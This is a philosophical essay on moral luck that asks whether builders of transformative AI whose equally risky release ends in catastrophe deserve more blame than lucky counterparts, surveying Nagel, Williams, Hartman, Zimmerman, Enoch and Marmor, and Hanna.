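# Moral luck and the judgment of those who build transformative AI

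## The question and the ideas it depends on

Moral luck occurs when people correctly pass moral judgment on someone for something that depends partly on factors beyond that person's control. Philosophers disagree about whether it exists. The question matters for judging the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because they impose a risk on everyone and do not fully control the result. If the result is a disaster, they can expect a great deal of blame, but it is less clear whether they would deserve more blame than if the same risk had turned out well.

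Suppose two AI laboratories are each about to train and release a system more capable than any before it. They have the same evidence, motives and precautions. Each puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and goes ahead. Training usually begins from randomly chosen numbers, and the two laboratories differ only in which numbers they draw. One laboratory's system works as intended and brings forward decades of medical progress. The other's has a flaw that no test then available could have found, and millions of people die. Do the builders at the unlucky laboratory deserve more blame than those at the lucky one?

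Every founder, manager and engineer at one laboratory has a counterpart at the other who knew, wanted and did the same things, so the comparison is always between counterparts, never between a chief executive and a junior engineer. In ordinary life a bad result often suggests that somebody was careless, but here nobody at the unlucky laboratory was any more careless than their counterpart. The example leaves open whether going ahead at 10 percent was acceptable. We can ask whether the disaster makes the unlucky builders more blameworthy if both laboratories were reckless, or blameworthy at all if both were justified.

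"AI builders" are the founders, leaders, researchers and engineers who develop the most capable AI systems. They may be building transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines this roughly as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns the size of the change, so a catastrophe could meet it as well as a golden age.

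In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares the release of a powerful new model to a taxi driver's offer to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström notes that the taxi's odds are known and those of a new AI model are not, that far more is at stake with AI, and that the taxi driver at least asks the passengers. He thinks these differences give AI companies a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. This duty concerns what companies should do before a release, so someone could accept it and still be unsure whether the result changes how much blame they deserve.

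### Two drunk drivers

The philosophical problem is easier to see with smaller stakes. In *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, Robert Hartman describes two people who drive home drunk from a party. Each swerves and hits the kerb. One kills a pedestrian standing there, and the other hits nobody because nobody was there. The two are otherwise exactly alike.

Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, observes that a drunk driver who kills someone would probably be prosecuted for manslaughter, while one who swerves onto an empty pavement is guilty of a far less serious offence. Other people will also reproach the lucky driver much less, and the driver will feel much less guilt.

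The control principle conflicts with this. It holds that people can be morally judged for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states a corollary, that two people ought not to receive different moral assessments if the only other differences between them are due to factors beyond their control. Both ideas are hard to resist. If a woman steps on your toes and you then learn that someone pushed her, you usually stop wanting to blame her.

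The two drivers differ only in whether a pedestrian was on the kerb, which neither of them controlled. So if the corollary holds, they deserve equal blame, and it is a mistake to judge the driver who killed more harshly. If that driver does deserve more blame, the corollary is false, and so is the control principle from which it follows. The unlucky laboratory is in much the same position as the driver who killed. The main difference is that nearly everyone agrees that drunk drivers are at fault, but there is no such agreement about the laboratories.

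Nagel refused to treat the drivers as a counterexample and drop the principle. He argued that when people notice a new way in which someone lacked control, they find that it matters there too, so the principle is not just a rule drawn from a few easy cases and stretched too far. He compared the problem to scepticism about knowledge, where consistently applying the ordinary ways of challenging a claim seems to leave nobody knowing anything. He concluded that in a sense the problem has no solution. Many philosophers since have been more hopeful and have tried to defend either the principle or the ordinary reaction to the drivers.

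Philosophers discussed this conflict long before it was called "moral luck". In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith wrote that only the intention behind an act can justly earn praise or blame. He thought everybody accepts this in the abstract but hardly anybody sticks to it in particular cases, and he called the discrepancy an "irregularity of sentiment". A generation later, Immanuel Kant held that a good will that achieved nothing would still shine like a jewel, and Nagel infers that Kant would have thought a bad will equally bad whether or not it succeeded. The modern debate began in 1976, when the British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" in a paper, expecting it to sound like an oxymoron. His main example was a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art. Nagel wrote a reply, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's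 *Moral Luck* judges Nagel's argument the stronger of the two.

### Four kinds of luck

Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck that affect what people judge each other for. Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, such as whether anyone was standing on the kerb. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices a person faces. Nagel imagines someone who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 and lived there harmlessly, but who might have become a concentration camp officer if they had stayed. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, including one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. Causal luck is luck in how earlier circumstances determine what one does, and it amounts to the problem of free will.

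Hartman adds more characters to the drunk-driving case to distinguish kinds of luck. One would have gone to the party and driven home drunk like the others, but her employer called her in to work that evening, so she did not drive drunk because of luck in her circumstances. Another would have done the same, except that a drunk driver killed her father when she was young and she grew up with a settled aversion to driving drunk, which is luck in character. Similarly, someone working in 1960 with the same ambition and appetite for risk as the founder of the unlucky laboratory never had the chance to endanger anyone by building AI.

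The example of the two laboratories is mainly about resultant luck, because the laboratories differ only in their results. But resultant luck is hard to argue about in isolation. Someone who says the builders deserve equal blame because nobody fully controls results may have to explain why blame can still depend on character and circumstances, which nobody fully controls either. Nagel thought that if we keep subtracting whatever a person did not control, the area left for legitimate moral judgment seems to shrink "to an extensionless point".

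### Judgments that are easy to confuse

Two people who disagree about the laboratories may be answering different questions, such as whether the result was bad, whether the act was wrong, how blameworthy the builders are, what the builders should feel, what they owe, or what the law should do about them. The result can matter to some of these questions and not to others. For example, one can consistently hold that the two sets of builders are equally blameworthy and that only the unlucky ones owe anybody an apology.

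Deciding whether the result was bad is easy, because millions of deaths are equally terrible whether a person or an asteroid causes them. But as Nagel points out, blaming someone means judging the person as well as regretting what happened.

Whether the act was wrong is harder, partly because people use the word in two ways. Sometimes they mean that the act turned out worse than the alternatives would have, in which case only the unlucky laboratory acted wrongly. At other times they mean that it was a bad choice given the information available, in which case the same verdict applies to every laboratory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this second standard as the usual account of what makes a decision justified. Calling an act wrong in either sense does not settle whether anyone is to blame for it. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle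 has done something that nobody should do knowingly, but may deserve no blame.

Blameworthiness is how much blame a person deserves, not how much they receive. The builders at the unlucky laboratory would certainly receive more blame. How much they deserve depends at least on their fault, which is whatever was wrong with their beliefs, motives, care or choice when they decided, regardless of what happened later. The size of the risk they took is normally part of their fault. Placani and Broadhead (2021), in *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*, imagine a man who fires a ten-chambered pistol at a woman. If her death counts as a loss of 100, the expected harm is 10 with one loaded chamber and 50 with five. Most people would blame him more for firing with five. One loaded chamber in ten matches the risk that the two laboratories took, although the man has no benefit to offer in return.

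Placani and Broadhead think that blame does not always vary with risk. A man who intends to blind someone may be as blameworthy with a 10 percent chance of success as with a 90 percent chance. The probability also depends on which group of similar cases one uses to calculate it. Transformative AI has no earlier cases to count, so the laboratories' 10 percent can only be a degree of belief. These points give no reason to blame one laboratory more than the other, because the builders at both held the same belief and acted on it in the same way. The dispute is over whether the deaths add to the blame the builders already deserve for that shared fault.

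The philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds that people can be responsible for more things without being more to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he separates the scope of responsibility (what someone is responsible for) from its degree (how responsible they are). On his view, the drunk driver who killed someone is responsible for a death and the other driver is not, but both are equally blameworthy. Philosophers disagree about whether scope can increase without degree increasing too.

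How a person should feel about harm they caused is a further question. In an essay reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Williams called this agent-regret, the regret people feel for harm they caused, even without fault. Others will rightly try to console the driver, but they would have some doubts about him if he were consoled too readily. Smith had noticed the same thing, and wrote that a person who kills by pure accident feels "piacular, though not guilty", where "piacular" means in need of atonement.

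Williams thought agent-regret shows that people cannot detach themselves from the unintended side of what they do and still keep their sense of who they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it more simply, saying that a driver can almost never be sure of having done everything possible, so it is reasonable to keep wondering. That reasoning fits the builders rather well, since few people who release a complicated system could be certain that another month of testing would have found nothing. On both accounts, agent-regret can be appropriate in someone who deserves no blame.

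What a person owes may depend on results even if blame does not. Hartman argues that a driver who killed someone ought to apologise to the victim's family and make what amends she can, and that an equally blameworthy driver who killed no one has no such duty. Debts of this kind can arise from very little fault. Smith cites a Roman law under which a rider who could not manage a frightened horse had to pay if it trampled a neighbour's slave. He adds that people would have thought it timid to refuse to ride the horse if there had been no accident. Williams suggests testing whether someone sees such a debt as purely financial by asking whether an insurance payment to the victim would settle that person's unease. Insurance cannot make up for some losses, and mass death is surely one of them.

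The law often bases punishment on results. American courts punish murder more heavily than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law, prescribes equal punishment for attempts and completed crimes in at least some offences. In Smith's example, a man throws a large stone over a wall into a public street without warning. He deserves some punishment even if the stone hits nobody. If it killed someone, he could be executed under the old law of Scotland, yet people would be appalled to see him hanged for a throw that harmed nobody.

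Such rules may not reflect what people morally deserve, because legislators also have to consider deterrence and privacy, among other things. Smith thought that if judges punished bad intentions as severely as bad deeds, every court would become "a real inquisition" and nobody would be safe from suspicion. Williams also set punishment aside as a separate question from the one that interested him. A statute that punished only the builders at the unlucky laboratory might therefore be a good one, even if their counterparts deserved as much blame.

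## Whether results change how much blame a person deserves

Philosophers who think results can add to the blame people deserve usually start from how people judge drivers, assassins and political gamblers. Those who disagree reply that such judgments mix blame with other things, and that the two laboratories deserve equal blame once we separate it from the rest.

### Munich, the Decembrists and the American Revolution

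Nagel's drunk driver was plainly at fault before the car reached the kerb. Nagel's political examples are closer to the situation of the AI laboratories, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the risk was worth taking. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement, which let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. In 1825 the Decembrists, a group of Russian officers, led their troops in a failed revolt against Tsar Nicholas I. In 1776 the American colonies declared independence from Britain, and they later won the war.

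Nagel imagines different outcomes for three historical events. If Hitler had died of a heart attack after occupying the Sudetenland, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs at Munich, but the agreement would not be the great moral disaster that made his name notorious. If the Decembrists had overthrown the tsar and set up a constitutional regime, they would be heroes. Because they failed, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. If the American Revolution had failed bloodily and led to worse repression, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped to bring on their compatriots.

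Nagel thinks that however sensible a decision was, given what anyone knew at the time, the person who made it could still be fairly reproached, depending on how it turned out. We can assess the decision in advance, but he thinks a further assessment has to wait for the result, because the result determines what the person has done.

The examples differ in how strongly they support the view that results change blame. Chamberlain wronged the Czechs in both versions of the story, so the result changes only the size of the wrong. The American founders would still deserve credit for a noble attempt if they had lost, but they would have more to answer for. Someone who thinks that results never affect blame can accept most of that, since people can have more to answer for without deserving more blame. The Decembrists are harder to explain on that view, because the result seems to turn blame into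 praise in their case.

A sceptic might say that these verdicts only express relief or horror once the news arrives. Nagel replies that people can state them beforehand. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't. Someone who starts a violent revolution knows that success will justify it and that failure will make them responsible for a great deal of useless suffering. Anyone else could make the same judgments in advance. Similarly, before training begins, a builder could write down how people should judge the decision if the system works and if it kills millions.

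This shows that the verdict need not be a change of mood, but not that it is correct. A magistrate could announce in advance that speeding drivers will pay double if a coin lands heads, and apply that rule consistently, but the rule would still be unjust. The parent on the stairs may also be thinking about how terrible their act is, rather than how much blame they deserve for it.

Nagel thinks some acts are "so bad in themselves, or so risky" that no result could make them all right, but he does not say how much risk is too much. If a 10 percent chance of mass death is too much, then success does not justify what the lucky laboratory did, even for someone who otherwise judges by results. The unlucky builders might still have done something worse, since one indefensible act can be more terrible than another.

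Since Nagel left the conflict with the control principle unresolved, a positive argument for counting results has to come from elsewhere.

### From luck in opportunity to luck in results

In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman looks for an argument that does not assume that the driver who kills deserves more blame. He describes three assassins who have accepted the same kind of job and prepared with the same care. Sneezy would have taken the shot, but an allergic fit prevents her. Off-Target fires, but a bird flies into the bullet's path. Bullseye fires and kills her victim.

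Sneezy and Off-Target differ by luck in their circumstances, and Off-Target and Bullseye differ by luck in their results. According to Hartman, the most popular position is that circumstances can affect how much blame someone deserves but results cannot. On this view, Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy, because she tried to kill someone and Sneezy did not, and exactly as blameworthy as Bullseye.

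Hartman thinks that the two comparisons are too alike to treat differently. In each, the assassins would have done the same thing in the same situation, and their states of mind are nearly identical. One assassin differs from the other only by an event that depended on her voluntary act: the attempt in Off-Target's case and the death in Bullseye's. So if a sneezing fit can affect how much blame an assassin deserves, that is evidence that a bird can too.

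A third laboratory might have the same plans as the other two but permanently lose power the night before training. Most people would blame its builders less than those who trained a dangerous system. Hartman argues that anyone who lets the power failure reduce blame should be ready to let the randomly chosen starting numbers affect it too.

One could reply that blame may depend only on what people freely do, and that Off-Target and Bullseye performed the same free action while Sneezy did not. Hartman answers that this assumes the point in dispute, and he challenges his opponents to find an independent reason for believing it. I think the challenge is fair, and the discussion of missed opportunities below suggests an answer.

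The usual reason for treating results as special is that it would be unfair to blame one drunk driver more than another because a pedestrian happened to be in the way. Hartman replies that blame for results can meet two reasonable standards of fairness. The event must depend at least partly on something the person freely did or failed to do, and the person must have had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Blaming the driver who killed the pedestrian meets both standards, because she chose to drive, could have arranged another way home, and could have foreseen that drunk driving might kill someone.

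He adds that people take on the risk of a bad result voluntarily, whereas nobody chooses the temperament or situation they start with. Anyone who does not want to kill someone by driving drunk can stay sober or call a taxi. The point applies fairly strongly to AI builders. The people at the unlucky laboratory could not have found the flaw, but they all knew they were accepting a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and they could have declined it.

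Michael Otsuka defends a similar view, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry summarises. He thinks people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid all blame. But if they knowingly take a bad risk, they can deserve more blame when it turns out badly. On his view, a careful driver who kills a dog that runs into the road deserves no blame. A reckless driver who kills one deserves more blame than a reckless driver who misses, because the dead dog's owner can reasonably feel more resentment.

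These arguments explain why the unlucky builders could not complain that they had been taken by surprise. They had a choice and knew what might follow from it. It is less clear that the lucky builders deserve less blame. The loser of a fair bet has no complaint about paying because both sides agreed to let chance decide who got the money. It is still an open question whether chance can decide how much blame someone deserves. Similarly, an opponent of moral luck can accept that the owner of the dead dog will feel more resentment but deny that the driver deserves more of it.

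Someone who accepts that results affect how much blame a person deserves still has to explain how they do so. The philosopher Steven Sverdlik raised this problem in 1988 and, according to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry, thought it was not obvious that anyone could solve it.

### Multiplying fault by harm

Nagel writes that in cases of negligence and attempted crime, people seem to judge overall culpability as the product of a person's fault and the seriousness of the result. He was describing ordinary judgments and did not propose a formula, but trying it with numbers shows what a literal reading would imply.

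Suppose we rate fault from 0, for someone who did nothing wrong, to 1, for someone who deliberately sets out to kill, and multiply it by the number of deaths. A murderer who kills one person then scores 1 × 1 = 1. If the builders at both laboratories have a fault of 0.3, the lucky laboratory, which kills no one, scores 0.3 × 0 = 0. If the unlucky laboratory's disaster kills all 8 billion people alive, it scores 0.3 × 8 billion = 2.4 billion.

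Neither score is believable. The rule multiplies by the number of deaths, so anyone who kills nobody scores zero, however reckless they were. The lucky builders risked everyone's life, yet they get the same score as someone who spent the day gardening. An assassin who shoots at someone and misses also scores zero, which is odd for a rule that is supposed to cover attempts.

At the unlucky laboratory, the number of deaths outweighs everything else. The builders score as much blame as 2.4 billion separate murderers, although they did not want anybody to die. Assigning them less fault hardly helps. With 8 billion deaths, a fault of one eight-billionth is enough to match the murderer of one person, so an engineer who was a little tired during a routine check could score more blame than someone who had planned a killing for months.

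One repair is to add a term for the risk that people took, so that they are still blamed if nobody happens to die. For example, we could multiply fault by the sum of expected deaths and actual deaths. A 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people gives 800 million expected deaths. Another is to cap how much a result can add to blame. In the simplest version, blame equals fault if nobody dies and twice the fault if anybody does. The table compares these rules for assassins who each had an even chance of hitting the target.

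| | Fault | Deaths | Fault × deaths | With a term for risk | With a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky laboratory | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 240 million | 0.3 |
| Unlucky laboratory | 0.3 | 8 billion | 2.4 billion | 2.64 billion | 0.6 |
| Murderer of one person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Assassin who misses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the term for risk, the lucky builders no longer score zero, but they too now score 160 million times as high as a murderer. The term may also count the size of the risk twice, because that size is normally part of what makes taking the risk someone's fault. If 0.3 already reflects that the builders were gambling with 8 billion lives, we should not multiply it by those lives again.

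Capping the blame that results can add gives a more sensible order. Unlucky builders deserve more blame than lucky ones, but less than someone who tries to commit murder. However, deaths after the first add nothing, so an accident that killed a single technician would add as much blame as the end of humanity. A gentler cap could let blame rise slowly with the number of deaths, but somebody would have to choose how slowly, and it is hard to see what could make one choice correct.

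A third repair would divide the total blame among everyone who contributed. If 5,000 people worked on the unlucky system and shared the 2.4 billion equally, each would still score 480,000. Each share would fall below a single murderer's only if there were more than 2.4 billion contributors. Dividing blame is doubtful in any case. Ten people who jointly plan and carry out a killing do not each deserve a tenth of a murderer's blame, and a laboratory cannot make its founder less blameworthy by hiring more staff.

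Nagel himself pointed out another difficulty. Decisions under uncertainty fit the pattern badly because the overall judgment can change from positive to negative with the result, whereas fault multiplied by deaths can never turn into praise. Counting lives saved as negative harm doesn't fix this, because it gives careless builders more credit than careful ones for the same result. Suppose the lucky laboratory's medical discoveries save 100 million people. Its builders then score 0.3 × −100 million, or −30 million, where a negative score means credit. A more careless laboratory with a fault of 0.6 would earn twice as much credit for saving the same number of people, and a laboratory with no fault would earn none.

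This leaves open whether results matter, but it suggests that their effect is limited if they do. In *Moral Luck Defended*, Hanna (2012) holds that luck in results cannot make the difference between deserving praise and deserving blame, but can affect how much of either a person deserves. On this view, unlucky builders would still deserve more blame than lucky ones, but good luck would not turn recklessness into heroism. We would also have to reject Nagel's verdict that success would have made the Decembrists heroes.

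### Judging only the choice

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor apply the control principle and its corollary strictly. In their version of the two drunk drivers example, Arnold meets nobody and Brian kills a pedestrian.

Most people would say that Brian did something worse. Enoch and Marmor reply that the event was worse, just as one earthquake can be worse than another, but that defenders of moral luck have to show that Brian himself deserves more blame.

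Defenders of moral luck might argue that people are responsible for what they do, and that only Brian killed someone. Enoch and Marmor reply that every act has many descriptions, and that people are not responsible for their acts under all of them. If the pedestrian Brian killed had been about to invent a cure for AIDS, Brian would also have prevented the cure, but hardly anyone would hold him responsible for the millions of deaths it would have averted. We therefore need a reason to hold him responsible for his act under the description "killing someone", and simply asserting that he is responsible would assume that moral luck exists.

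Their own test is how foreseeable or likely the result was, given the information available when the person acted. A pedestrian's death is the sort of thing that drunk driving risks, so it counts against Brian, and the same risk counts against Arnold. Cynthia, a third driver, takes every care but kills a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly, and this death does not count against her. By this test, the builders at the two laboratories deserve equal blame, because both groups foresaw the same catastrophe and gave it the same probability.

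Many people will still feel that Brian should face harsher treatment. Enoch and Marmor can accept that because they separate blameworthiness from reactions such as punishment, public condemnation and remorse, which can have other justifications too. An accident can also be evidence that a driver was more reckless, though the example of the two laboratories rules this out.

They make a similar point about who should pay when a gamble fails. Someone who makes a sound investment and loses her money deserves no criticism, but nobody owes her a refund. A society can have good reasons to make people bear the losses from risks they take, such as giving them the right incentives, without thinking that the losers are morally worse than the winners.

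Enoch and Marmor imagine a case that leaves no doubt about fault. You face two handles, and a hundred people will die unless you pull the right one. You can pull only one, and you know nothing that could help you choose. Morality requires you to guess, and you guess wrong. You are clearly not to blame for the deaths. But Hartman and Otsuka could agree, because they also think a person must have had a fair chance to avoid blame. The case shows that a terrible result cannot make a faultless person blameworthy, though it leaves open whether a result can add to the blame of someone who was already at fault.

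Enoch and Marmor admit that they assume the control principle without much argument. They think it has enough intuitive support that only very strong reasons should make us drop it, and they ask for a clear example of two people who differ only by luck and who differ in the blame they deserve, not merely in what happened or in how others should treat them. Someone who thinks Arnold and Brian are already such an example will not be persuaded. But Enoch and Marmor do show that denying moral luck requires us to give up less than it seems to, because we can still have reasons to treat the two drivers differently in many ways while believing they are equally blameworthy.

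### What resentment responds to

The weakest point in this argument is the distinction between deserving blame and being a fitting target for other people's reactions, because some philosophers think these are the same thing. If being blameworthy just means that resentment is appropriate, and the pedestrian's family is right to resent Brian more than Arnold, then Brian is more blameworthy.

Enoch and Marmor answer that resentment is appropriate because a person is blameworthy, not the other way around. They add that even if certain core reactions do make up blame, others, such as punishment, do not, so many of our intuitions about luck could be about those other reactions. This second point doesn't account for the family's resentment, which looks like as clear a core reaction as any.

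More recent arguments try to close that gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts Andrew Khoury (2019) among the philosophers who follow Adam Smith in holding that people are really responsible for something like their intentions, not for the results. One argument for this view is that we resent people for showing too little regard for us or for others, as they do when they are reckless or malicious. A death may draw our attention to someone's recklessness, and grief makes the resentment far more intense, but the death is not evidence that the person cared any less than we would otherwise have thought.

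Suppose a pathologist finds that Brian's pedestrian had a fatal heart attack a second before the car struck, so Brian killed nobody. The finding matters to a court, and perhaps to Brian, but it would be strange to conclude that he had shown more respect for pedestrians than we believed. Similarly, in the case of the laboratories, we learn from the disaster how dangerous the system was, which the builders had no way of knowing, but nothing new about how much they cared for the people they endangered.

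A defender of moral luck can reply that an intention's significance only becomes clear from its results, so recklessness that kills millions is worse recklessness. This is true in the sense that the unlucky builders' willingness to take the risk is far more regrettable than the lucky builders'. But a more regrettable attitude need not be more disrespectful, and if blame is a response to disrespect, the two laboratories are equally blameworthy. Someone could still insist that blame is also a response to harm. That view is coherent, but I find it hard to reconcile with the heart attack.

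People who hold this position can still acknowledge the deaths by using Zimmerman's distinction between the scope of responsibility, which is what a person is to blame for, and its degree, which is how much blame they deserve. Rik Peels (2015), in *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, illustrates it with two people who shoot at a target although they know that two young girls are playing nearby. One of the girls comes out of the bushes and a bullet kills her. Only the person who fired it is to blame for her death, but both shooters are equally blameworthy because they took the same risk. This example fits AI laboratories better than one about assassins, since neither shooter wanted anybody to die.

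It may seem odd that someone could be blameworthy for more things without being more blameworthy, because the two usually go together. A poisoner with ten victims is worse than a poisoner with one, normally because the first meant to kill ten people or made ten separate decisions to kill. When the decisions and motives are the same, as in the example of the shooters, they can't explain why one person is blameworthy for more things than the other.

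Some philosophers attribute belief in moral luck to errors of judgment, while others argue that denying moral luck rests on a mistake. Hartman, developing an idea of John Greco's, distinguishes a person's moral record from their moral worth. The record covers the particular things for which someone deserves praise or blame. Worth is how good or bad a person is, which depends on what they freely do and would freely do in other situations. The two drunk drivers are equally bad people, and Hartman thinks we mistakenly infer from this that they deserve equal blame.

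This narrows the disagreement to whether the catastrophe adds to the blame the unlucky builders deserve. Hartman and Zimmerman could agree that the unlucky builders are no worse as people than their counterparts, and that only the unlucky builders have a catastrophe on their record. Hartman concedes that an explanation of how opponents came to be mistaken carries little weight until there is separate reason to think they are mistaken, so neither side can win with such an explanation alone.

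### People who would have done the same

If the unlucky builders deserve no extra blame because they did not control the result, it seems nobody should deserve extra blame for having had an opportunity that others lacked. An engineer might have applied to the unlucky laboratory and missed out on the job because her application got lost in the mail. If it had arrived, she would have done everything the successful applicant did. She had no control over the mail, just as the laboratory had no control over its random numbers. Is she as blameworthy as the person who helped build the system?

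Zimmerman thinks that results do not change how much blame a person deserves. Hanna describes his example of two assassins, George, who shoots and kills his target, and Georg, who cannot shoot because a truck blocks his view. Zimmerman considers them equally culpable because Georg would have freely killed his target if the truck had not been there. He extends this to differences in character. Suppose Georg held back only because he was timid, or because he was deaf and never heard the insults that provoked George. Zimmerman thinks he is still as culpable as George, provided that he would have killed without that feature.

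The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that people who would have done wrong in other circumstances may not be responsible for anything in particular, so the scope of their responsibility can be zero even when its degree is as high as a murderer's. Zimmerman allows one possible exception, for traits a person could not lack and still be the same person. Otherwise he accepts that all of us are blameworthy and praiseworthy in ways we have never imagined. An engineer who was rejected for a job but would have taken the same risk as the one hired would be equally blameworthy, and so would anybody in 1960 who would have taken that risk if computers had been powerful enough.

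Enoch and Marmor try to make this easier to accept. In their example, Green and White each resolve to kill Orange, and Green gets there first. If Green says White is just as bad, White can answer that they will never know for sure. On this explanation, we hesitate to condemn White because we are unsure what he would have done, not because we think mere opportunity matters. In support, they note that people condemn someone more readily the closer that person came to acting, which makes sense if closeness is evidence of what the person would have done. We would probably judge the rejected engineer more harshly than someone who remarks at dinner that he would have built the system too.

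Hanna gives cases in which uncertainty is not the problem. Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes another route. Jimmy would therefore freely break his promise in some circumstances. If that made him as culpable as if he had broken it, his precautions would not have reduced his culpability at all. Similarly, suppose an engineer knows she would cut corners under competitive pressure and turns down a job at an AI laboratory for that reason. It would be perverse to blame her as much as the people who took the job and cut corners.

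Someone might limit the principle to situations that people cannot control. Jimmy can choose his route, so his weakness would not count against him. But Hanna observes that if the McDonald's closed for good, Jimmy could no longer choose to drive past it while it was open, so he would become as culpable as a promise-breaker that day. His blameworthiness would depend on strangers' business decision, which is the sort of luck the principle was meant to exclude.

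In a later reply, described in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Zimmerman proposes weighing everything a person would do in every situation. Jimmy would give in if he could not avoid temptation, but he would also avoid it whenever he could, and that counts in his favour. If somebody who actually broke a promise had exactly the same dispositions, it might be reasonable to judge the two alike. Hanna is not persuaded. He suspects that Georg seems as bad as George because Georg was trying to kill someone and luck interfered, whereas Jimmy planned to keep his promise.

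Hanna's other main case, which is further from real life, is Jenny, who lives in a peaceful, isolated utopia and has never needed the strength of character to resist a tyrant. She would collaborate with a regime like Nazi Germany's if she lived under one. Hanna denies that this makes her as culpable as a Nazi collaborator, because nobody has reason to worry about how they would behave in every conceivable situation. Zimmerman would apparently judge Jenny and the collaborator equally culpable if he knew every fact about them.

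Hartman challenges the same view, that people can deserve blame for what they would have done in other circumstances, by asking what blame is for. He imagines Charles, who has never been reckless with money but would gamble away his family's savings if he lost his job, which could easily have happened. An angel tells his wife this, and she blames him. Charles believes such gambling is wrong, has no plan to do it, and has no idea that he ever would, so her blame could only bewilder him, and he has nothing to apologise for. Hartman allows that blaming someone can be inappropriate even when they deserve it, so the case is evidence against the view but not proof. Still, a retired schoolteacher would be just as bewildered if someone blamed her for the AI system she would have built had she gone into computing.

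There may also be no fact about what people would freely have done. Hanna discusses Zimmerman's fallback suggestion for this case, which is that if there was a 99 percent probability that Georg would have fired, either he is 99 percent as responsible as George or there is a 99 percent chance that he is equally responsible. Hanna asks us to imagine that the truck moves and Georg has a clear shot but decides not to take it. It may still be true that he would probably have fired, but he is surely not 99 percent as culpable as a murderer. If he was that culpable until he lowered the gun, then people can be guilty of what they will probably do and clear themselves by not doing it.

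These cases make Zimmerman's position hard to accept. But they refute the rejection of luck in results only if rejecting that kind of luck commits us to rejecting the other, which is less certain than it first appears. Hanna shows that the control principle does not entail its corollary, that luck alone can never justify assessing two people differently. The control principle permits us to judge George for a murder and Georg for a plan to murder, since each depended on something under the man's control, but the corollary forbids it.

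Giving up the corollary removes the pressure to treat the rejected engineer like the one who got the job, but it also removes the quickest argument that the two laboratories must be equally blameworthy. Hanna is inclined to think that either every kind of luck can affect blame or none can, though he admits that some principle might rule out only luck in results.

I think luck in circumstances differs from luck in results in a way that could matter for blame. Luck in circumstances determines which choices people get to make, but they still have to make them. As Hanna himself says, lacking control over one's options does not mean lacking control over which option one takes. The engineer who got the job could have refused to start the training run, and did not. The rejected engineer never faced that choice, and might have refused if she had. Luck in results comes after the last choice, when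 the person has nothing left to do well or badly. If blame is for how people use the control they have, it makes sense that luck in circumstances affects it and luck in results does not.

This is an answer to Hartman's challenge about the assassins, since Off-Target pulled the trigger and Sneezy never had to decide whether to. Hartman could object that it still assumes people are to blame only for how they use their control, and not also for what results. There seem to be no further arguments at that point, and people have to decide which of the two claims they are less willing to give up.

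### The verdicts on the two laboratories

Each position's answer depends on whether it was acceptable to go ahead at 10 percent. If it was reckless, Hartman's arguments imply that the builders at both laboratories deserve blame and that the unlucky ones deserve more, though they don't establish how much more. Even then, on Nagel's account of ordinary judgment, success might fully justify the lucky builders, unless the risk was one that no result can justify.

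Enoch and Marmor, Zimmerman, and others who judge only the choice hold that success does not reduce blame. If the unlucky builders deserve severe blame for gambling with everyone's life, so do the lucky ones, even while patients recover thanks to their system. There might be good reasons to thank the lucky builders or let them keep their profits, but these would be reasons to treat them well and would not reduce the blame they deserve. Zimmerman would also blame everyone who would have done the same in their place. People who think it matters whether someone had the opportunity to act would not blame those others, but would still judge the two laboratories alike.

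Now suppose the gamble was justified, so that any well-informed and conscientious person would have taken it. Enoch and Marmor hold that people who make a justified gamble are not to blame if it goes wrong, so on their view nobody is to blame for the disaster. Otsuka's position implies the same, because it lets a bad result add to a person's blame only if the risk was a bad one to take. Hartman's examples do not cover this case, since they all concern people who were already at fault. Of the views considered here, only the one Nagel finds in ordinary judgment allows blame for the unlucky builders, because it holds that even people who decide sensibly can be open to blame if things turn out badly.

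## Gambles that only success could justify

Bernard Williams thought that some gambles are neither justified nor reckless when someone takes them, whereas the verdicts on the two laboratories relied on every gamble being one or the other. His main example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art. The painter knows and cares that they will suffer. He does not know whether he has the talent to paint anything that would justify leaving them, and he can find out only by going.

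Williams argues that when Gauguin chooses to go, he can point to nothing that would show he is right. He gains a basis for thinking that he was justified only if he then paints well. If he turns out to be a poor painter, he has nothing to set against what he did to his family. Williams's wording is cautious, as Lang (2018) points out in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, because a basis for thinking that one was justified is less than a justification.

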